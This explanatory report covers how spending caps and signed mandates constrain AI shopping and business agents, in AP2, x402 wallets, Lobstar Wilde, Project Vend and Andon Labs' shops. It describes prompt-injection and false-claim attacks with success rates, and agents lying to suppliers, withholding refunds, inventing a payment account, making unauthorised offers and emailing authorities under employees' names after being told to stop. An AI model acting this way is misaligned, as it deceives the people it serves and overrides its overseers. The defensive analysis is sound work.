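Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, lets an agent prove to sellers and payment companies what its user authorized. Outside researchers have tested it closely because Google publishes the specification and sample code. Google announced AP2 in September 2025. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added purchases that an agent completes while its user is away (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, *Beyond the Mandate*, 2026).

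Purchases in the task mode of Google's Gemini assistant now go through AP2, and users can set a hard spending cap beforehand, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). Steele (2026) reports in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* that Google made the task mode free in six countries in November.

### Two kinds of purchase mandate

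A purchase mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user authorized an agent to buy, and on what terms. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the seller, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the payment companies. These companies include the credential provider, the wallet or similar service that holds the user's payment details.

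Either kind can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, and a closed mandate authorizes one particular purchase. They can carry these conditions:

| Mandate | Possible conditions | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Allowed sellers, acceptable products (by product code), quantities | The seller |
| Payment | Minimum and maximum amount, allowed payees and payment methods, dates, repeat purchases, total budget | The credential provider and, where one is involved, the card network |

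The agent drafts the mandates, but a separate screen shows them to the user and gets their approval. AP2 calls this screen the trusted surface and doesn't allow it to contain a language model. When the user is present, the trusted surface signs the closed mandates with the user's key. When the user will be away, it signs open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so another agent can't use them.

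Ordinary software must run the checks, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else. If the software doesn't recognize a condition, it must treat it as failed. However, the seller checks the conditions on the goods, which protects an honest seller from a faulty agent but does much less to protect the user from a dishonest seller.

### A $150 rabbit, with the user present

One of AP2's examples is the purchase of an adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150. With the user present, it runs as follows:

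1. The agent and the seller put together a cart. The seller signs the checkout, which commits it to supplying the rabbit at that price.
2. The agent gets the user's payment options from the credential provider, picks one and drafts both mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the seller, the item, the quantity and the total. The user approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
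4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The agent gives the seller the token and the checkout mandate. The seller compares the mandate with the cart and starts the payment, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.
6. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code calculated from the seller's signed checkout. If someone raises the price to $180 after the user approves, or attaches the payment to a different cart, the hash no longer matches and the purchase fails.

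### A $199 shoe, with the user away

In another example, the user wants a particular gold shoe in women's size 9 and signs the terms in advance:

1. The agent drafts open mandates for one pair of that shoe, from one named seller, at a maximum of $200. They expire after an hour.
2. The user approves them on the trusted surface and leaves.
3. The agent puts the shoe in a cart, and the seller signs a checkout for $199.
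4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout and presents them together with the open ones.
5. The credential provider checks the payee and compares $199 with the $200 maximum. The seller checks the product code and the quantity. If everything passes, the payment goes ahead.

At $201 the credential provider should refuse. At $199 it approves, even if the same shoe costs $150 elsewhere.

The shoe is an easy case because a product code identifies it exactly. AP2's documentation also includes an example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to write as a condition, but no standard condition covers distance from the stage. Unless the agent lists acceptable seats by their codes, two back-row seats for $990 would satisfy the mandate. A seller who is unsure about a vague request can ask the user to confirm, but a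 seller trying to fill back-row seats has little reason to do so.

A condition on the seller can also restrict less than it appears to. Aviv and colleagues point out that a user may approve a mandate for a marketplace while an unnamed business behind it supplies the goods.

The $200 maximum applies to each payment. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the earlier attempt failed, but it lets payment companies decide whether to reject overlapping requests. If a hijacked agent got two $199 purchases past the checks, the user would pay $398. AP2 suggests letting ordinary code control the agent's key so the model can't sign twice on its own.

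For repeat purchases, the user can sign a mandate that sets a total budget. With a $1,000 budget, the eleventh monthly purchase of $100 fails. This cumulative cap works only if the companies that check the mandate keep a complete running total.

### What the signatures prove

If the shoe purchase passes every check, the signatures show that someone with the right key approved the terms, that nobody changed them afterwards and that the purchase met them. Like Mastercard's signed records, the signatures don't show that the user understood the terms or that the shoe was a sensible choice.

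Sometimes they don't directly show the user's approval either. AP2 lets the company behind the agent sign with its own key after asking the user, and the sample mandate for the gold shoe is signed this way. A seller that trusts the company can reasonably rely on the signature. But if the user later accuses the company of never asking, the signature is weak evidence because the company produced it.

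AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, and in the documentation they tell developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. They rely on the signed conditions to keep the worst financial and logical effects of a bad choice "strictly bounded". The conditions do limit the money spent on one purchase, as long as the mandate contains a maximum. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) found in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the conditions empty. The software reports no violations when it has no conditions to check, so the main protection is then the user's own check of the cart.

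Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk. One of the eight, misleading the agent before anyone signs, scored 7.2 out of 10. The scores are judgments of severity that assume no extra defenses, and they don't measure how often attacks succeed. No complete public deployment existed at the time, so the researchers demonstrated the high-risk threats on a system they built.

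### Tracing a disputed purchase and paying for it

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (August 2026), Aashis Luitel argues that accurate records may still leave a dispute unresolved. Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three may be correct, but none connects the charge to the task. The $30 limit doesn't prevent the purchase, because the shirt costs less than that.

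AP2's documentation requires a seller to receive a checkout mandate before it completes a sale. A user who asked only for a search would not have signed one, so the order should fail. But an agent with a saved card could still buy the shirt from an online shop that doesn't require mandates.

On the question of who pays, the documentation largely concedes the point. It presents the mandates as evidence that helps card networks decide who is accountable, for example by comparing the signed checkout with the customer's complaint. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* explicitly leaves dispute resolution outside its scope. How much the evidence helps depends on what went wrong:

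- **No valid mandate:** The records point to the seller or payment company that went ahead without one.
- **A broken condition:** If the user signed a maximum of $200 and paid $230, the credential provider should have refused.
- **Every condition met, but the wrong purchase:** The records show that the seller and the payment companies did the required checks. The user has the same limited remedies as the buyer of the brown shoes.

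Wagman (2026) describes the underlying problem in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge."

The evidence is also split between companies, as it is under Verifiable Intent. A payment mandate could show a bank the signed maximum, which a bank may not see today, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). But the details of the goods go to the seller. In a dispute, someone has to combine the two records, and AP2 does not yet define an automatic way to request the missing part.

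PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a standard that records the terms an agent accepts before it buys and stops riskier choices until a person approves them. The standard would suit the non-refundable bookings and long subscriptions that a card limit doesn't catch. US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel objects that the bill doesn't expressly require records that link the companies involved, which the shirt buyer would need.

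### Agents misled within their limits

The first published attack on AP2 was a small test of version 0.1. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten normal trials, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. When they hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, clearly contradicting the user's request in six of them. The mandates stayed valid throughout. The test covered only one task and one model, so it can't show how common the weakness is, and ranking a product first doesn't mean the agent would go on to buy it.

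Louck and colleagues tested version 0.2 on a much larger scale. Some of their attacks also used hidden instructions. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model for Google's sample agents, one attack made the agent look up another customer's payment details in 90% of 50 trials. Another corrupted the cart in 56% of 50 trials. The success rates were 32% and 14% before the researchers reworded the attacks twice, so the final figures apply to a persistent attacker. A spending cap wouldn't limit the lookup, which involves no spending and harms someone other than the user. Google accepted the lookup as a bug of moderate severity and began work on a fix.

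The most relevant attack for spending limits contained no instruction at all. The seller's text made a false factual claim, for example about whether a cheaper product was still available, and the agent then chose a more expensive one. Across 90 scenarios for most models, this misled them at very different rates:

| Model | Share of trials in which it chose the dearer product |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
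| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

More capable models weren't reliably safer, since both Pro models did worse than the older Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 did well because it tended to treat the claim as something to verify. It checked with the seller, suggested another product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. Some models can therefore resist such a claim, but a user can't easily tell which ones.

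Microsoft had seen similar differences in 2025 with Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. Some models, including GPT-4o, sent payments to sellers that used prompt injection, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attacks. The models also tended to accept the first offer they received, so a seller could gain more from answering quickly than from having the better product.

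Louck and colleagues also tested false claims on Google's own consumer assistant. When they pasted the most effective claim into the chat, the assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When it read the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials, compared with none of 12 when the page lacked the claim. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The filter apparently covered what users typed but not what the assistant read, where a dishonest seller would place the claim. Google has since moved Gemini's task mode to a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which the study did not cover.

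### How well the signed conditions held

To see what AP2's conditions would have stopped, Louck and colleagues applied them to manipulated purchases by 27 versions of models from six companies. The list of allowed payees rejected all 634 purchases that redirected the money. A maximum set at the requested price rejected all 534 purchases in which the seller had raised the price from $349 to $401.35 and all 567 in which the agent had chosen a more expensive product. But it passed all 597 that contained an unwanted extra item, because the total hadn't changed.

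A maximum therefore works well against overcharging when it is close to the right price. A user who names a particular product can set it there. But people often delegate shopping because they don't know what is available or what it costs, and they set a generous limit to give the agent more options, which also lets a dishonest seller overcharge up to that limit.

Louck and colleagues propose additional checks that compare the cart with the listing the agent saw, which would catch the extra items and altered prices. The checks accepted all 68 carts in which a false claim had led the agent to a more expensive product, because the seller really did offer that product at that price. For these cases, the researchers suggest asking the user whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match. This rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases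 in which the user wanted the more expensive product and hadn't set a budget.

The rule triggered no questions in eight similar purchases with a budget, because under it a budget counts as permission to spend up to that amount. This avoids needless prompts, but presumably also lets a manipulated purchase through if it costs less than the budget. Someone who sets a limit of $50 for a $30 bicycle light may get less protection from a $48 substitute than someone who sets no limit and has to confirm the choice.

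### Small losses across many users

Suppose 100,000 cyclists each ask an agent for a bicycle light and sign a spending limit of $50. A suitable light costs $30. A dishonest seller lists a similar one for $48 with a false claim about the cheaper model, and every agent reads the listing. If the agents are misled as often as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was in the test, 73,300 of the cyclists buy the $48 light. Each of them overspends by $18, for a total of about $1.3 million. At Claude Opus 5's rate, the total would be about $22,000.

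No payment exceeds its limit in either case. The limits bound the total only loosely:

total loss ≤ number of purchases × (maximum per purchase − value of what the user receives)

If the lights are worthless, that comes to 100,000 × $50, or $5 million. The $1.3 million is an illustration rather than a forecast, because few listings would reach every agent and the researchers chose wording that worked. Some of the more expensive lights may also be slightly better.

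Losses like these can grow large before anyone notices. A user who receives a working light for $48 has no obvious reason to complain, and may not think $18 is worth disputing. Many agents also run on the same model, so a sentence that misleads one will probably mislead many. Human shoppers can be fooled too, but they differ more from one another, and some would check the claim and report the seller.

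A lower limit reduces the possible loss but also blocks some legitimate purchases. A maximum of $35 would block the $48 light and let a seller overcharge by at most $5 on the $30 price. If all 73,300 misled agents overpaid by $5, the total would be $366,500. But the limit would also block a $30 light from an honest seller who charges $6 for delivery.

Someone who can see many users' purchases could set a more useful limit. A marketplace might pause a new seller after $10,000 of sales to agents and compare the seller's claims with other listings. If each light sold for $48, the pause would come after 208 lights, when buyers had overspent by about $3,700 in total. The seller could try again under another name, so the marketplace would also need to check who is behind each account.

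## Agents with a fixed fund: the Lobstar Wilde wallet and Anthropic's shop

The simplest cap on an agent's spending is a fixed sum of money with no credit. A cryptocurrency wallet can work this way, because the network rejects any transfer larger than the wallet's current balance. The check has no metering delay and, unlike with a card, a seller can't collect more afterwards.

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away cryptocurrency worth several times what its owner had put into its wallet. An agent that ran a small shop for Anthropic never had much money to lose, but it offered a contract and a job that might have broken the law.

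### How a $300 gift became 52 million tokens

Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, gave the AI agent Lobstar Wilde a wallet with about $50,000 of SOL, the Solana network's currency. According to HODL FM, Pash announced that the agent was to turn this into $1 million and had instructions to "make no mistakes". The agent ran on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's emails the same month.

Strangers then created a cryptocurrency called LOBSTAR, directed some of its trading fees to the agent's wallet, and gave the agent 5% of all the tokens (here, units of the currency). The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars of LOBSTAR, sending it to people who begged for money on X, and mocking them in public. Writing as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash traced what happened next to a crash:

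1. A tool name in the agent's conversation exceeded the model provider's limit of 200 characters. Every request that included the conversation then failed, even the one that would have summarized it.
2. Pash started a new session. The agent's saved files survived, but they didn't mention the strangers' gift of tokens. The agent read its old messages and resumed its habit of sending tokens to beggars.
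3. Someone on X asked for 4 SOL, a little over $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR.
4. The agent checked its balance only after the purchase. It took the 52 million tokens in the wallet for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

At the market price, $300 bought about 36,000 tokens, so the agent sent nearly 1,500 times too many. Public blockchain records show the transfer, but the explanation comes from Pash. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) cites observers who suspected a misplaced decimal point or a similar error. Pash's version seems more likely, because a misplaced decimal point would be unlikely to produce a transfer equal to the wallet's whole LOBSTAR balance.

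Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $250,000 (ForkLog) to $450,000 (Pash). OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. These figures are the number of tokens multiplied by the market price, which a large sale would have pushed down. In a common type of automated exchange, a pool that holds x tokens and y dollars pays y × d / (x + d) for d more tokens. If such a pool held 10 million LOBSTAR and $84,000, selling it 52.4 million tokens would bring in about $70,500, or 16% of their value at the market price. The recipient sold part of the gift for about $40,000, according to Whale Alert.

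### Why $50,000 was not the cap

Pash's own money was barely affected. The mistaken transfer included about $300 of tokens that the agent had bought, and the rest had been a gift. Pash reports that the publicity brought in so many trading fees that the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day. But the agent still gave away an asset worth perhaps nine times the original deposit, because the balance is a cap only on what the wallet happens to contain:

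most the agent can send = deposits + gifts + earnings + any rise in the price of its holdings

Anyone who knows a wallet's address can usually send tokens to it. At the higher valuations, the strangers' gift let the agent send up to about $490,000 instead of about $50,000, and nobody had to approve the increase. Pash could have kept the cap near $50,000 by running a program that moved any excess to a second wallet whose key the agent didn't hold.

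A $500 limit on each transfer would have been even simpler. It would have allowed the $300 gift and blocked the transfer of 52 million tokens at any of the estimated prices. It would also have still applied after the crash, because the wallet's software would have enforced it regardless of what the agent had forgotten.

The limit would have to be in dollars, and many wallet limits are not. Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* gives an example of a rule that accepts any transaction of up to 1 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network. If the price of ETH doubles, so does the limit in dollars. The rule also counts only ETH. To send a different token on Ethereum, a wallet calls that token's program, and the call normally carries no ETH, so the rule on its own would accept a transfer of a million dollars in another token. Coinbase's developer documentation includes an example that combines the 1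 ETH limit with a list of approved addresses, which would block such a transfer unless the token's program was on the list.

A limit on the number of LOBSTAR tokens would have a similar weakness. A cap of 40,000 tokens would have allowed about $340 at the time of the transfer, but would allow $3,400 if the price rose tenfold. A dollar limit avoids this but needs a reliable price, and someone could briefly push down the price of a rarely traded token to get more of it past the limit. If an agent only needs to pay for things, its operator can avoid most of these problems by keeping the agent's money in USDC, a token designed to stay worth one dollar, and blocking transfers of anything else.

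### How x402 wallets enforce a limit

x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for things over the web without an account or a card. It takes its name from 402, the code with which a web server reports "Payment Required". Cloudflare's *x402* describes the basic exchange. Suppose the bicycle shop's agent wants a delivery estimate that costs one cent, and its wallet holds 100 USDC:

1. The agent requests the estimate from a delivery company's server.
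2. The server replies with the code 402, the price and instructions for paying.
3. The agent asks its wallet service to sign an authorization for that amount.
4. The agent repeats the request with the authorization attached. The server verifies it, usually through a company called a facilitator that also transfers the money, and returns the estimate.

Before the third step, the agent can check whether its wallet holds enough to pay. Fireblocks, which provides wallets to companies, warns that this check is "not a spending limit". It only stops the agent from signing a payment that would fail. If the server's price is 80 USDC instead of one cent, the check still passes because the wallet holds 100 USDC.

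Fireblocks enforces the real limits when the agent asks for a signature. The agent doesn't hold the wallet's private key, so it can't pay if Fireblocks refuses to sign. With a cap of 1 USDC per payment, Fireblocks would reject the request for 80. The shop also needs an hourly or daily cap to limit repeated payments. Fireblocks recommends combining these limits with a small balance and regular top-ups, which have to count toward the total:

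| Arrangement | Most the agent can spend in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 100 USDC, no top-ups | 100 USDC |
| Balance restored to 100 USDC every morning | 3,000 USDC |
| The same top-ups, with a cap of 20 USDC a day | 600 USDC |

The balance check doesn't change any of these figures.

The cap on each payment also has to suit the type of payment. x402's documentation defines one type, "upto", in which the buyer authorizes a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. Because the seller decides the final charge, the wallet's rules have to check the authorized maximum. In another type, designed for many tiny payments, separate authorizations accumulate against one reusable channel, so a cap on each authorization would not limit the total.

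Wallet providers also differ in what they count and who can change the limits. Circle, which issues USDC, applies a default limit of 100 USDC a month to agents' wallets. Its transfer limits count only USDC and its euro equivalent, so they wouldn't have counted a gift of LOBSTAR. To change a limit, the user must enter an emailed code, according to Circle's setup instructions. The bicycle shop's agent could read that email. Fireblocks advises companies to require two people to approve every change. Coinbase's wallets for agents have limits per session and per transaction, and keep the private keys away from the language model, according to The Paypers.

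A list of approved recipients suits payments to known suppliers, but it would have defeated the purpose of Lobstar Wilde's gifts, which went to strangers. Pash could instead have required a person to approve any large transfer.

### Anthropic's shop and its metal cubes

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment in the company's San Francisco office. For about a month in 2025, an agent that Anthropic called Claudius, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the products, set prices and messaged customers on Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, supplied the goods and restocked the refrigerator.

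Claudius started with a fixed balance, instructions to make a profit, and a warning that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. The warning was only text in the prompt, but Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

The shop lost money. The largest fall in its value came after an employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube. Others wanted cubes too, and Claudius bought many and priced them below cost. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. Employees also talked it into giving discounts and free goods. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the 25% employee discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

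A small fund works well for losses like these, because the agent can't buy more cubes once the money is gone.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports much better results from a second phase with newer models. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also instructed it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with negative profit margins became rare.

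Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. An approval step adds little protection if the approver tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks.

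### Onions, a security guard and an invented account

During the second phase, an employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour replied with terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The employee would buy the onions directly, and the two sides would then settle the difference between the fixed price and the actual one. The shop would owe $60 if the price rose to 80 cents a pound, and $260 if it doubled to $1.30.

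Signing the contract would have cost nothing, so a spending cap wouldn't have stopped it. Another employee did, by pointing out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans onion futures in the United States. The act may not cover this contract, although Anthropic accepts that it prohibits contracts of this kind. The act prohibits onion futures traded on an organized exchange or under its rules, and this was a private deal over Slack. An ordinary agreement to deliver onions in January would probably have been legal. Seymour's version was legally riskier because it only settled a price difference, which may make it a swap, and federal law generally restricts private swaps to parties with substantial assets.

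After an employee reported thefts from the refrigerator, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's 2025 minimum wage of $16.50. Another employee intervened before any work took place, so no one was underpaid. If someone had worked 20 hours a week on those terms, the shop would have paid $200 a week and owed at least another $130. The employer could also have faced penalties, although Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

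Claudius also proposed messaging the supposed thieves to demand payment, though it did not know who they were. Accusing the wrong person could have damaged that person's reputation and exposed the company to a defamation claim, again without reducing the fund.

In the first phase, Claudius for a time told customers to pay through a Venmo account that it had invented. If the account belonged to someone, customers could have paid a stranger. Even a spending cap of zero would not prevent this kind of loss, because the money comes from the customer. A company may be held liable for such errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave incorrect information about refunds.

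Some dishonest acts even increase the fund. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that in an earlier vending-machine simulation, the agent promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. Nobody lost real money. In a real shop, each unpaid $50 refund would leave the balance $50 higher than if the agent had paid it, and underpaying a guard would raise the balance in the same way. An owner who judged the agent by its balance would think it was doing better.

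In Project Vend, the human check could not catch most of this, because a person was involved when Claudius bought something but Claudius could make promises over Slack without anyone's approval. Colleagues happened to notice the onion contract and the job offer because both appeared in the office chat. In the first phase, Claudius's email tool couldn't reach outsiders. A shop dealing with the public would need to require approval for contracts and job offers before the agent sends them, whatever they cost.

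### The store in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm

Andon Labs has since given agents more power outside the office. Wall Street Journal reporters testing one of its vending machines persuaded the agent to give goods away and to buy a PlayStation and a live fish, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the machine went bankrupt.

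The San Francisco store, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. Its founders signed a three-year lease, put $100,000 into a bank account and gave a debit card to an agent called Luna. In a September headline, Slashdot described the store as having no customers and "losing money fast". If the money runs out before the lease ends, the founders will presumably still owe rent.

Luna's decisions about people carried more risk than its purchases. *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* (Saporiti) reports that Luna was not transparent with job applicants. California's law requiring bots to identify themselves in some commercial and political conversations probably doesn't cover job interviews. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten its own attendance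 policy until someone reminded it.

The dismissal was probably lawful, since California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason. It would be unlawful if the real reason were something like the worker's race or disability, which is harder to rule out when an agent enforces a forgotten policy against only one person. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, not the agent, employs the staff and has built in protections for them. A worker with a valid claim could therefore bring it against Andon Labs, and the $100,000 would not limit the award.

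Andon's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April with an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. By 11 May, less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, though much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the small café. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributes such orders to the model's limited memory, because older orders drop out of the text it can read. A limit of 500 napkins in the ordering tool would have helped.

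In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's language model bill matched or exceeded the café's revenue. If Andon Labs pays that bill from a separate account, the café's bank balance doesn't reflect one of its largest running costs.

The more serious problems involved other people's time and names. Mona emailed the city's alcohol licensing office under employees' names, and did so again after being told to stop, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Swedish law makes it a crime to pose as another person without permission if that causes the person harm or inconvenience. An agent probably can't commit a crime, but an employee whose name appears on a misleading application may have to explain it to the authorities.

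Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours. Sweden generally requires at least 11 consecutive hours of rest a day. Sending a message doesn't necessarily break that rule, but requiring a barista to answer it at midnight might. The café could easily prevent this by holding Mona's messages until the next shift.

Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that the experiment burdens people outside it. Mona sent the police a permit application with a made-up sketch, and sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it needed to correct its own mistakes. If 20 suppliers each spend 15 minutes on such an email, they lose five hours of work that the café's accounts don't record.

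### Claims that can exceed the fund

Lobstar Wilde's activities after the mistaken transfer carried the same kind of risk. The agent paid strangers $500 each to complete tasks it had invented. It asked a man in Utah to walk towards a mountain until he had to climb, and Pash reports that the man climbed a peak in the snow. He came back safely. A wallet limit of $500 per transfer would have allowed the payment, but if he had fallen, his medical bills could have been far higher than the fee.

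The fund limited what each owner could lose through the agent's payments. Pash could lose the original $50,000 and whatever the wallet received later, and Anthropic could lose the shop's money and stock. But a legal claim against an owner is not limited to the money in the agent's wallet, and an agent that spends only a few dollars could still cause a large claim. If a court held Pash responsible for an injured climber, it could award more than the wallet contained. Emrah Karakaya of Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology raised a similar question with Brooks about the café, asking who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning.

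An owner can limit some of this exposure by running the business through a limited company, whose creditors can usually claim only the company's assets. This comes closer to capping the owner's losses, though owners and directors can still be liable for their own negligence and sometimes for unpaid wages. It would not reduce the harm. If a company with $20,000 and no insurance owes an injured customer $200,000, the customer bears most of the loss.
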